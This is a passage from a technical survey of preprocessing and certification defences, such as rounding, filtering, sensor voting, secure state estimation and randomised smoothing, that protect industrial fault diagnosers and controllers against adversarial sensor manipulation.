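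The image classifiers in *Feature Squeezing* did not have this problem. They lost less than two points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when inputs were rounded to only 16 levels, without retraining. Photographs are far more redundant than a set of process readings, which may explain much of the difference.

The benchmark therefore supports calling the defence "model-agnostic" only in a limited sense. The same transformation works with different types of network, provided that the operator can have each one retrained and revalidated. Adversarial training also requires this, but retraining on rounded data needs no manipulated examples and takes about the same resources as ordinary training.

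### Combining rounding with adversarial training

If the model has to be retrained anyway, it makes sense to include adversarial examples in the training data. Xu and colleagues combined rounding with this adversarial training on MNIST in 2017, using attacks that did not take the rounding into account. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, one-bit rounding alone gave 93.03% accuracy and adversarial training alone gave 92.38%. A model trained on PGD examples with a budget of 0.3 fell to 14.84% accuracy when the attack used a budget of 0.4, but reached 94.21% when its inputs were rounded first. Handwritten digits are unusually easy to round, so other data may not benefit as much.

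The industrial version manipulates each training window with FGSM at a budget of 0.1, rounds the result and trains the diagnoser on it. Pozdnyakov and colleagues reason that rounding weakens the manipulated examples, so they disrupt learning less. The combination had a clean accuracy of only 0.79 with 32 rounding levels, but 0.89 with 256, almost the same as the undefended model's.

Without rounding, training on FGSM examples at that single budget also kept clean accuracy at 0.90, but it left the model vulnerable at other budgets, including 0.05 and 0.2. With rounding added, accuracy under FGSM stayed between 0.75 and 0.81 over the whole range. These figures appear to come from the 256-level version, since accuracy under the mildest noise was 0.86, well above the 32-level version's clean accuracy.

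The combination is weaker against PGD than against FGSM. Its accuracy under PGD was 0.68 at a budget of 0.06 and 0.42 at 0.30, compared with 0.77 and 0.75 under FGSM. An attacker who can run FGSM needs little extra skill to run PGD. Adversarial training on PGD examples over a range of budgets held up much better, with accuracies of 0.76 and 0.73, but its clean accuracy was 0.77.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues acknowledge that the combination is weak against large perturbation budgets, but still recommend it because it needs few resources and reduces clean accuracy only slightly. Their recommendation is reasonable if the intruder is limited to single-step attacks or very small changes. If the intruder can run PGD on the model, the combination loses most of its protection at budgets well within the tested range. A plant that needs protection against such attacks would have to use PGD training and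 accept its 13-point loss.

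## Filtering readings over time, by frequency and across redundant sensors

Unlike rounding, a filter combines each reading with earlier ones from the same sensor or simultaneous ones from different sensors, so a false value that disagrees with the rest has less influence. Control engineers know this kind of preprocessing best because plants already filter many signals to suppress noise.

### Four filters and one spike

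Let xₜ be the reading at time t and yₜ the filter's output. A moving average takes the mean of the last n readings:

yₜ = (xₜ + xₜ₋₁ + … + xₜ₋ₙ₊₁) / n

An exponential filter mixes the new reading with its own previous output, so it has to store only one number:

yₜ = λ · xₜ + (1 − λ) · yₜ₋₁

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ smooths more. Both are simple cases of a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variation and weakens fast variation. Running the exponential filter a second time, on its own output, gives a stronger low-pass filter:

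uₜ = λ · yₜ + (1 − λ) · uₜ₋₁

A median filter sorts the last 2k + 1 readings and outputs the middle one:

yₜ = median(xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋₂ₖ)

In the following example, a tank level stays near 500 mm, and an intruder forges one reading of 560 mm at step 4. The average and the median each use three readings, λ is 0.3, and every filter starts from a steady 500 mm.

| Step | Reading | Average of 3 | Exponential | Exponential applied twice | Median of 3 |
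|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500.0 | 500.0 | 500.0 | 500 |
| 2 | 501 | 500.3 | 500.3 | 500.1 | 500 |
| 3 | 500 | 500.3 | 500.2 | 500.1 | 500 |
| 4 | 560 | 520.3 | 518.1 | 505.5 | 501 |
| 5 | 501 | 520.3 | 513.0 | 507.8 | 501 |
| 6 | 500 | 520.3 | 509.1 | 508.2 | 501 |
| 7 | 501 | 500.7 | 506.7 | 507.7 | 501 |
| 8 | 500 | 500.3 | 504.7 | 506.8 | 500 |

Only the median filter removes the spike. The moving average turns one error of 60 mm into three errors of 20 mm. The exponential filter cuts the peak to 18 mm, but the error takes many steps to fade. The double exponential filter cuts the peak to 8 mm, but the error takes even longer to fade. With each of these three filters, the errors eventually add up to the original 60 mm, so a controller that accumulates error over time reaches the same total as it would without filtering. All four filters also delay the response to genuine changes,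 which matters in a control loop.

### What passes through

How much a filter removes depends on how fast the false part of the signal changes. If it oscillates at ω radians per reading, the exponential filter leaves this fraction of its size:

λ / √(1 + (1 − λ)² − 2(1 − λ) · cos ω)

A constant offset has ω = 0, so the fraction is exactly 1. The table gives the surviving share for the same filters as before.

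| How the false component varies | Average of 3 | Exponential | Exponential applied twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One cycle per 100 readings | 99.9% | 98.5% | 97% |
| One cycle per 20 readings | 97% | 75% | 57% |
| One cycle per 5 readings | 54% | 29% | 9% |
| Up and down on alternate readings | 33% | 18% | 3% |

A constant offset also passes through the median. None of these filters would reduce the flow-meter bias in the earlier tank example, so the tank level would drift just as fast. A slow drift in a reading passes through almost unchanged. If an intruder raises a level reading by 0.1 mm every second and the filter runs once a second, the exponential filter's output climbs at the same rate, 0.23 mm behind. After an hour, both the reading and the filtered value are about 360 mm too high.

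How much averaging weakens a gradient attack depends on how often the perturbation changes sign. If the sign of FGSM's perturbation varied at random from one reading to the next, averaging five readings would shrink its typical size from ε to ε/√5, or 45% of the original, but if the sign stays the same throughout the window, averaging has no effect. An attacker who knows about the filter can look for a perturbation whose sign rarely changes.

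Experiments on other kinds of signal are consistent with this. In *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2022), low-pass filtering removed much of the FGSM perturbation from data such as recorded speech commands, because the perturbation had high-frequency components. An attack restricted to the low frequencies already present in the data survived the filter much better. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024) found that, for classifiers of radio signals, a low-pass filter removed more of the perturbation than of the signal only at low cut-off frequencies. At higher cut-offs, it affected both about equally.

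An attack on one window of readings may continue to work as the window moves on. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) studies a classifier that processes beam-loss readings through a sliding window to help align a crystal that steers stray particles in an accelerator. The researchers optimised a single perturbation of the recording to make the classifier misclassify as many consecutive windows as possible, and they still found smooth adversarial sequences. Averaging the classifier's answers over time would not correct an error that persists from window to window.

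A low-pass filter might help protect fault diagnosis against fast perturbations. The rounding results on the Tennessee Eastman benchmark suggest that most diagnoses depend on large, sustained movements, which a filter preserves. Averaging five readings would also reduce random noise from 0.06 standard deviations, where the undefended network performed badly, to about 0.027, where it performed much better. But five readings span 12 minutes at that plant's sampling rate, and the network would probably need retraining on smoothed data, as it did with rounding. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a filter on this benchmark.

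### The limit of the median

The median of 2k + 1 readings lies between two genuine readings as long as an attacker has forged at most k of them, however extreme the forged values are. The median and the k values below it make k + 1 values, so at least one of them is genuine, and the same holds for the median and the k values above it. An attacker who forges k + 1 values can set them all to the same number, and the median will then equal that number.

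A median over time removes forged readings only if they fill less than half its window. At one reading per second, a median of five removes forgeries of up to two seconds. An attacker who controls a sensor can keep forging for hours, making every value in the window false. The median also doesn't remove a small shift applied equally to all readings, because the median shifts by the same amount. In image research from 2017, Xu and colleagues reported that median smoothing worked particularly well against attacks that alter few pixels, but *Adversarial Example Defenses* showed that an attacker who knew about the smoothing could defeat it.

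*SHIELD-IDS* (2026) describes a network intrusion detector that replaces each feature with the median of itself and its two neighbours in the feature list, then has six different classifiers vote on the result. The stated reason for using the median is that attacks such as FGSM produce isolated spikes, but this is doubtful because FGSM changes every feature by the same amount. Neighbouring features may also be unrelated. If a tank level were listed between a pump's status and a pH value, the median could replace the level with one of those, and the result would depend on the order of the columns. A median over time or across sensors that measure the same quantity avoids this problem.

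*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) uses smoothing as one of six ways to alter the data. The defence trains a separate copy of the classifier with each alteration and averages their outputs. The reasoning is that the copies agree on easy inputs, while on difficult ones their average tends to be closer to the right answer than a single copy's output. A plant would have to train and approve six models, and so lose the main practical advantage of preprocessing.

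### Voting between sensors

A plant can also take the median across sensors. Suppose three transmitters on one tank read 1,200, 1,204 and 1,900 mm. The median is 1,204 mm, and an attacker who controls only the third transmitter can move it only between 1,200 and 1,204 mm. The median of three readings passes a limit exactly when at least two of them do, so tripping on the median is equivalent to the two-out-of-three voting used in safety systems.

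Voting among three sensors catches a constant bias on one of them, which is the main thing filtering over time misses, because the biased reading differs from the other two for as long as the bias lasts. Voting also needs no model of the process. However, it requires two extra sensors for every protected quantity, which a plant can justify for a few critical measurements but rarely for 50.

### Using a process model to correct false readings

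A process model can reduce that cost by making different kinds of sensor check one another. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many false sensors such a model can tolerate. Control theorists call this problem secure state estimation. The model is linear:

hₜ₊₁ = A · hₜ

yₜ = C · hₜ + eₜ

The state h is a list of n numbers, such as levels and temperatures, that determines how the process evolves. The matrix A describes that evolution, and C converts the state into p sensor readings, written y. The attacker adds e, which is zero for untouched sensors and can take any value for the others. The equations omit known control actions because the defender can subtract their effect.

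Correction fails when two different states produce the same readings at too many sensors. Suppose their readings differ at only two sensors. By forging one of these, an intruder can produce data that fit either state with exactly one forged sensor, and no calculation can determine which state is real. To correct any q forged sensors from T time steps, the readings of any two states must therefore differ at more than 2q sensors:

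|supp(Cd) ∪ supp(CAd) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)d)| > 2q for every d ≠ 0

In this condition, d is the difference between two states, supp is the set of sensors at which that difference appears, and the bars denote the number of those sensors. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the condition is necessary and sufficient, and that using time steps beyond the first n does not increase q. Since there are p sensors, q is always less than p/2. Three copies of one sensor give q = 1, the same as two-out-of-three voting.

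This example, which is not from the paper, shows what the model adds. A tank has two level sensors and a flow meter on its outlet. Suppose it drains by gravity, and a simple linear model has a tenth of its contents leaving at each step. A flow equivalent to 100 mm per step then implies a level of 1,000 mm. A difference in level appears at all three sensors, so q = 1. If one level sensor reads 1,400 mm while the other level sensor and the flow meter both indicate 1,000 mm, the majority gives the level as 1,000 mm.

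If a pump sets the outflow instead, the flow no longer depends on the level, so a difference in level affects only two sensors' readings and q = 0. If one level sensor has been wrong by a constant amount since the recording began, the defender can tell that the two level sensors disagree but not which one is wrong.

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all linear systems reach the maximum, which is the largest whole number below p/2, or 20 for the 41 measured variables of the Tennessee Eastman process. "Almost all" has a technical meaning here, and the exceptions are systems with special structure, such as the pumped tank. Real plants have plenty of structure, so an engineer has to check the condition for each one. The direct method tests up to 2ᵖ combinations of sensors, which is about 2.2 trillion for 41 sensors.

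Changing the local control can raise the number of false sensors that the system can correct. Fawzi and colleagues considered a local loop with trustworthy wired sensors beneath a supervisory system that receives readings over vulnerable links. For a controllable plant with one control input, they showed that engineers can tune the local loop so that the supervisory system can correct the maximum number of false sensors, with almost no restriction on how fast the loop responds. In the pumped tank, a trusted controller that speeds up the pump as the level rises would have a similar effect, because the flow would then carry information about the level.

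The ideal estimator recovers the state by finding the smallest set of forged sensors that would explain the data. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Fawzi and colleagues therefore also used an estimator that minimises the total size of the errors instead of the number of forged sensors. This estimator is efficient to compute, but it requires the stricter condition that no q sensors account for half or more of the difference between any two states. With identical sensors and a single time step, it returns the median.

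The same paper shows that if any controller can stabilise the plant despite attacked sensors, a resilient estimator feeding an ordinary controller can too, which is a reason to treat the estimator as preprocessing. The theory deals with conventional controllers. A learned controller could take the same estimate as input, but the stability proof would not automatically cover it.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

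The basic theorem assumes an exact linear model, no measurement noise and a fixed set of attacked sensors. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) defends the last assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than the estimation, and that an intruder who controls one is likely to keep it. The survey also states the theorem in its now usual form, known as sparse observability. To correct attacks on q sensors, the state must still be determined by the sensors that remain after any 2q are removed.

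Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. In *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues ran Kalman filters, the standard estimators for noisy linear systems, on different subsets of sensors to find a reliable subset. They also derived the best achievable error bounds. *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (2018) gives an estimator with bounded error for noisy systems under a slightly weaker condition than sparse observability.

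A bounded estimation error can still be too large for the controller. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) gives a condition under which the error during an attack stays below the bound for normal operation. If an attack can push the error past that bound, any safety guarantee that relies on the bound no longer holds. Engineers can assume a larger error from the start, but this may make the control more cautious and less efficient. The paper's result covers only linear systems.

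According to *An Optimal Graph-Search Method for Secure State Estimation* (2019), correct estimation is impossible once half or more of the sensors are under attack, but this limit applies to methods that return a single estimate. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) avoids it by returning a set of possible states that is certain to include the true one. The method tolerates attacks on all but one sensor, and the attacked sensors may change over time, provided the untouched ones always suffice to determine the state. However, a learned controller normally takes one list of numbers, so it would need redesigning to use such a set.

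*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) studied learned control in mobile radio networks, where a monitor is supposed to step in before the controller causes harm. The monitor depends on the same measurements as the controller. If so many sensors are attacked that the measurements no longer determine the state, the safety guarantee fails all at once, even where the state estimate would only get gradually worse.

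All these estimators are designed for errors of any size on a few sensors. A typical adversarial perturbation slightly changes every sensor's reading, which violates the assumption that most are untouched. If an intruder raises each of three level readings by 1.5 mm, their median also rises by 1.5 mm. Voting and secure estimation therefore complement rounding or autoencoders but cannot replace them.

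### Common-mode attacks

A common-mode attack corrupts several redundant sensors through something they share. The theorems limit how many sensors can be false, but an intruder may be able to falsify several in one step. Three level transmitters wired to one PLC give q = 1 in theory, but an intruder who takes over that PLC can falsify all three readings at once. The same applies to sensors that share a network switch, password or firmware flaw. If all three transmitters report a false level of 1,900 mm, voting accepts it, and operators may trust it more because the sensors agree.

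Redundancy therefore helps only to the extent that the channels are independent. Differences in wiring, manufacturer and measuring principle each make a common-mode attack harder. Another option is to protect a few sensors especially well. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) describes an algorithm for choosing those sensors so that an intruder has to take over more of the rest. In the pumped tank, protecting one of the two level sensors would settle any disagreement between them.

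Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, provide some evidence that even one related measurement helps. They used recorded attacks from the SWaT water-treatment testbed and assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector but had to send the same false readings to the detector and the PLC. One attack overstated a tank's level so that the tank would run dry. When the detector modelled only this level, a gradient search found readings that raised no alarm and would still have emptied the tank. When the detector modelled one more variable, the search evaded it only with readings that would not have emptied the tank.

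They could not test the physical effect on the real plant, and the recordings contain only a limited set of attacks. The result also depends on the detector and the PLC receiving the same data. Erba and colleagues studied an attacker who could send separate false data to the detector and evaded it in real time.

### Frequency features on water data

A detector can use the frequency content of each signal as its input instead of filtering out fast variation. Kravchik and Shabtai tested this on two water datasets. They found each signal's dominant frequency with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into oscillations, and cut the recording into overlapping windows one to two periods long. They then divided each window's spectrum into ten bands and gave the two or three highest band energies to an autoencoder.

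Slow attacks should stand out when readings are converted to frequency features, because a long attack is concentrated in a few frequencies. A short spike spreads over many and becomes hard to detect. On SWaT, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.844 with ordinary readings to 0.873 with frequency features. On BATADAL, a simulated water network with hourly readings, a score that gives equal weight to detection speed and accuracy rose from 0.926 to 0.969.

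Kravchik and Shabtai achieved an even higher F1 score on SWaT, 0.879, by applying principal component analysis, a classical linear method, to windows of ordinary readings. They also excluded sensors whose behaviour differed between the training and test recordings, but an operator could not identify those sensors in advance. The frequency method therefore had a small advantage over one autoencoder, but not over every simple alternative.

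Its window length is also hard to choose. BATADAL has a daily cycle of 24 readings. In the runs that Kravchik and Shabtai list, the F1 score peaked at 0.897 with 36 readings per window and was 0.765 with 64 and 0.631 with 128. On SWaT, the detector merged closely spaced short attacks into a single long one. The method was unsuitable for WADI, the water-distribution testbed. Only 44 of its 127 variables had a clear dominant frequency, with a period of 24 hours, while the attacks lasted about ten minutes. Consumer demand drives that process and changes hourly, as it does in many real supply networks.

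None of these runs involved an attacker who knew about the frequency features. Kravchik and Shabtai tested gradient attacks only on the detectors that used ordinary readings.

### Input purification on a PLC testbed

*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent industrial figures, from a liquid-mixing testbed built with a Siemens PLC and industrial network equipment. The attacker is a learned system that disturbs the process slightly at chosen moments, wearing out equipment and degrading the product without triggering the attack detectors. The defences include input purification, which denoises or spectrally smooths each time window before the detectors score it. The table gives recall averaged over the attack conditions.

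| Defence | Recall |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of three neural detectors | 0.33 |
| Adding thresholds that adapt to recent normal variation | 0.37 |
| Adding input purification | 0.39 |
| Adding adversarial training against a fixed attacker | 0.49 |
| Adding adversarial training against an adaptive attacker | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement-learning detector alone | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement-learning detector, ensemble and adversarial training | 0.52 |

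Purification raised recall by two percentage points if the first additions are cumulative, as their order suggests, or by six if Pasikhani and colleagues added each one separately to the ensemble. Either way, the detectors still missed 61% of the attacks with purification, and adversarial training helped more. The comparison also includes a "stealth" score, which adds no information because it always equals one minus recall. The table gives no false-alarm rate for the individual defences, which makes the small gain from purification harder to judge.

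The type of attack probably explains part of this weak result. The attacker changes the timing of messages but not their contents, so a smoothing filter has no false values to remove. The averages also combine very different results for different attackers. Even after adversarial training, the individual detectors' recall was 0.68 to 0.73 against an attacker with no knowledge of them, but only 0.05 to 0.08 against one with full knowledge.

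## Adding random noise and certifying the result

In randomised smoothing, the plant runs the model on many noisy copies of the same input and combines the answers. This can provide a proof, called a certificate, that the defence stops an attacker who knows about it. Rounding, autoencoders and low-pass filters come with no such proof. Adding noise once, before a single run of the model, adds almost no computation, but it mainly hinders attackers who learn by querying the model.

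### One noisy copy against query attacks

A score-based query attack uses only the scores that the model gives each class, without needing gradients. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The attacker computes the margin, which is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. The attacker then alters the input slightly, queries the model again and keeps the alteration if the margin has shrunk. Once the margin is negative, the model's answer is wrong.

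Noise makes the margin vary from one query to the next, so the attacker sometimes keeps a useless alteration or discards a useful one. The attacker can counter this by querying each version many times and averaging the results. Suppose the margin has a standard deviation of 0.05 under the noise, and a useful alteration lowers it by 0.01. The difference between two averages of n queries then has a standard deviation of 0.05 · √(2/n). Reducing this to 0.005, half the size of the effect, takes n = 200, or 400 queries for one comparison. At the Tennessee Eastman rate of one sample every three minutes, that is 20 hours of live queries, any of which could raise an alarm. An attacker with a stolen copy of the model can run the same queries offline, without the delay or the risk of an alarm.

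Adding noise once to an input does little against a transfer attack, because the perturbation remains and the attacker doesn't need to query the target. The noise can also change correct answers on clean inputs, so Fu and colleagues prefer to alter the model's scores after it has run. One such defence kept 61.7% accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs, but only 41.5% once the attacker alternated between lowering and raising the observed margin. Most controllers can't use score-altering defences, because their output is the valve command itself.

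### How randomised smoothing produces a certificate

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee in the form now in general use. The smoothed model g returns the class that the original model f is most likely to choose when its input is noisy:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + z) = c)

Here z adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to every reading. Suppose the top class has a probability of at least p, with p above one half. Then g gives the same answer for every perturbed input x + δ whose Euclidean length ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is less than

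R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution, giving 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. This two-class bound combines all other classes into one with probability 1 − p. If the runner-up has a probability of at most q, the radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is at least as large as the two-class bound.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the algorithm estimates it:

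1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent answer as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

The guarantee holds against adaptive attackers because of how the noise overlaps. An attacker can move the centre of the cloud of noisy inputs by δ but cannot remove the noise. If δ is short, the old and new clouds largely coincide, so a class that dominates one cannot be rare in the other. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible model for a given p has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. For that model, the probability of the top class falls to

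Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. The result stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), and any other model with the same p does at least as well.

This argument uses only p and the length of the attack, so it holds even if the attacker knows the model, the noise level and the whole procedure. Fu and colleagues list randomised smoothing among methods that often fail under adaptive attacks, but within the certified radius the theorem rules out such failures, apart from the small chance of a sampling error. However, the attacker must not be able to predict the random draws, so fixing the random seed to make the outputs repeatable would undermine the guarantee.

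In operation, the plant receives only the manipulated readings x + δ, so it has to compute the certificate from those. The certificate is still valid, because if the true readings lie within R of the received ones, the smoothed model would have given the same answer for both. But it shows only that the attack did not change the answer, which may have been wrong even without the attack. Cohen and colleagues also point out that a perturbation slightly shorter than R can push the vote close to a tie and make the algorithm abstain. An intruder could use this to stop a fault diagnoser from giving an answer, without ever making it give a wrong one.

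### The certificate for a window of sensor readings

Suppose a fault diagnoser receives readings from 52 sensors over 32 time steps, or 1,664 values, each measured in standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The certificate therefore covers a change of up to 0.58 in a single value, or equal changes of up to 0.58/√k in each of k values.

| What the attacker changes | Values | Certified change per value (standard deviations) | On a tank level with a standard deviation of 50 mm |
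|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor at one time step | 1 | 0.58 | 29 mm |
| One sensor throughout the window | 32 | 0.10 | 5.1 mm |
| All sensors at one time step | 52 | 0.081 | 4.0 mm |
| Four sensors throughout the window | 128 | 0.051 | 2.6 mm |
| Every value | 1,664 | 0.014 | 0.7 mm |

The certificate guarantees very little against an attack that changes every reading. In the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, the FGSM attack with a budget of 0.03 nearly halved the undefended network's accuracy. Its perturbation has a Euclidean length of 1.22 over all 1,664 values, more than twice the certified radius. The smoothed model might still resist this attack, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

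The certificate is more useful against an intruder who controls one sensor and wants to stay hidden. It covers a bias of 5 mm on the tank level for as long as the intruder maintains it, because each new window has its own certificate. It gives no guarantee against crude forgery, because a level reading that is wrong by two standard deviations throughout the window produces a perturbation about 19 times the certified radius. Voting between sensors suits that case much better.

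Raising σ enlarges the radius but gives the model noisier data. At p = 0.99, the noise on each reading must be about 18 times as large as the change certified on every reading. To certify against the 0.03 attack, the plant would have to add noise of about half a standard deviation to every measurement.

### Models that tolerate noise

The theorem holds for any model, but a model that performs badly on noisy inputs has a low p and therefore a small radius. The undefended TCN in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark performed badly with noise of 0.06 standard deviations, so it probably would not reach a p of 0.99 on many windows with noise of 0.25.

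The usual remedy is noise-augmented training, which means training the model on inputs with the same noise it will receive in use. Cohen and colleagues trained their image classifiers this way in 2019, but accuracy still fell as the noise increased. On ImageNet, a classifier with σ = 0.25 was 67% accurate, and 49% of images were certified correct at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.00, accuracy was 44%, and 12% of images were certified correct at a radius of 3.0.

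*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* reports tests of added noise on sensor-like data, using 128 collections of time series from various fields. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both training and use lowered clean accuracy from 0.823 to 0.759. Training took 7% longer than ordinary training, whereas adversarial training with PGD took 22 times as long. The study did not calculate certificates.

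The rounding results are a rough guide to what a retrained fault diagnoser might achieve. Rounding to eight levels introduces a typical error of about 0.29 on the assumed grid, and the TCN still reached an accuracy of 0.80 after retraining. Independent noise may be easier to tolerate, because averaging 32 readings of a steady signal reduces it from 0.25 to 0.044. But a network with an accuracy of about 0.80 would probably be unsure about many windows, and its certificates for those would be small or absent.

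Training the model on noise means changing and revalidating it, which preprocessing was supposed to avoid. Denoised smoothing leaves the original model unchanged and places a separately trained denoiser in front of it. Each noisy copy passes through the denoiser and then the model, and the votes are counted as before. The proof still applies because the denoiser and model together serve as f.

The autoencoder in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark is already a simple denoiser, but a denoiser used for smoothing would have to remove much stronger noise without removing faults. It would also have to run once for every noisy copy of the input.

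### Model runs and cycle time

The number of noisy copies limits the radius even if every copy gets the same answer. When all n copies agree, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). The table applies this to the industrial example with σ = 0.25.

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower bound on p | Certified radius | Certified change if every value moves |
|---|---|---|---|
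| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 0.023 |

Certifying the radius of 0.58 therefore requires at least 688 copies, and more if any of them disagree. Certifying a change of 0.03 on every value would take about 14 million unanimous copies, so adding computing power is not a practical way to certify against the attack at this noise level.

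In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify an ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies, and 15 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 image. Predicting a label without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies, but the algorithm abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

Fault diagnosis leaves enough time for these repeated runs. If a sample arrives every three minutes, each of 688 runs can take about a quarter of a second. Even with 100,000 runs, each can take 1.8 milliseconds, which is probably enough for a server running a network as small as the TCN. A control loop that repeats ten times a second leaves only a millisecond for each of 100 runs, and 100 runs certify little. Per-decision smoothing therefore suits diagnosis and slow setpoint advice far better than fast control on a PLC.

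Engineers could also compute certificates in advance on recorded data. This would show how often the model is certifiably stable, but it would not certify a new window that arrives during an attack.

### Policy smoothing for a whole episode

Certifying each decision separately does not fully protect a closed loop. If an attack changes one decision, the process moves into a state that the earlier certificates did not cover. The attacker can also watch how the process responds and adjust the next perturbation.

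Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore certified the total reward over an episode, a run with a fixed maximum length. The reward is the score that the controller learned to maximise. Individual actions may change under attack as long as the total stays high enough. The attacker has one budget B for the whole episode:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ B

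The controller adds fresh noise to each new observation and runs once. If it reaches a given reward in a fraction p of unattacked episodes, it still does so under any attack within the budget with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

For p = 0.99, this probability is 0.91 if B equals σ, 0.63 if B is twice σ, and 0.25 if B is three times σ.

The formula matches the one for a single decision, but the proof is harder because the noise affects the process and the attacker can react to it. Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound is still no worse than it is against an attacker who uses the whole budget on one value in the first observation.

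Policy smoothing does the repeated runs of the model beforehand, outside the control loop, so each decision needs only one run. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 simulated episodes to calculate each bound. An industrial controller trained on a simulator, like the one at ENEOS, could go through the same procedure, but the guarantee would apply to the simulated plant. If the real plant behaves differently, p may differ too.

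The method also requires care with stored readings, because many controllers use the last few observations as well as the newest one. Kumar and colleagues assumed that the attacker can alter a reading only when it first arrives, and they kept both the perturbation and the noise on that reading fixed for as long as it stayed in memory. This assumption excludes an intruder who can rewrite the stored history.

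Kumar and colleagues tested four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, and the Atari games Pong and Freeway. The car task is the most similar to moving a valve because its action, acceleration, is continuous. On Pong and the pole task, the smoothed controllers' guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward undefended controllers achieved under attack. The smoothed controllers did considerably better under attack than guaranteed, but the researchers could not tell whether the certified bound was loose or the attack was weak.

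The main obstacle in a plant is that one fixed budget has to cover the whole run. The Pong result covers a single point, about 100 time steps, and the certificates did not scale to a full game. A chemical plant may run for months. With B = σ = 0.25, an intruder who biases one sensor by 0.1 standard deviations uses up the budget after about six readings, or 18 minutes at the Tennessee Eastman rate. After a day, the length of the perturbation is nearly 9σ and the guaranteed probability is practically zero. The diagnoser in the earlier example was certified against almost the same bias indefinitely, because each window had a new budget.

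### Certifying actions and valve positions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, gave the attacker a new budget ε at every step, where ε now limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation at that step. Their framework can certify single actions for controllers that choose from a fixed list, such as pump on or pump off. These controllers estimate a value for each action, namely the total reward they expect after taking it. Smoothing averages these values over noisy copies of the observation and rescales them to between 0 and 1. If the best action has value v₁ and the next best v₂, the choice cannot change within a radius of

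r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(v₁) − Φ⁻¹(v₂))

With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.074 when the two best actions have values of 0.80 and 0.60, but only 0.004 when the values are 0.80 and 0.79. The radius is therefore close to zero when two actions are nearly tied, although choosing the second-best action then loses little value if the estimates are right. Rescaling the values requires the highest and lowest possible values, which Wu and colleagues had to estimate from a sample of states.

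For the reward over H steps, they derived a bound on any chosen percentile. The smoothed controller's median reward under attack is at least as high as this percentile of its unattacked rewards:

Φ(−ε√H/σ)

With σ = 0.25, ε = 0.025 and 100 steps, median performance under attack is guaranteed to be at least the 16th percentile of normal performance. With 400 steps, the guarantee falls to about the 2nd percentile. A per-step budget avoids the artificial limit on the whole episode, but the guarantee still weakens as the episode gets longer. Wu and colleagues also found a stricter lower bound by searching through every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause. This search requires a deterministic process, and no real plant is deterministic.

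They applied these methods to nine ways of training a controller. Noise-augmented training did not stand out. On Freeway, its certificates barely improved when they increased σ, while the certificates of methods that trained against worst-case perturbations improved more. Freeway tolerated noise up to σ = 1.0, but Pong needed σ to be kept to about 0.01 to 0.03. Some controllers that performed equally well under attack had very different certificates, so testing against known attacks cannot replace calculating the certificates.

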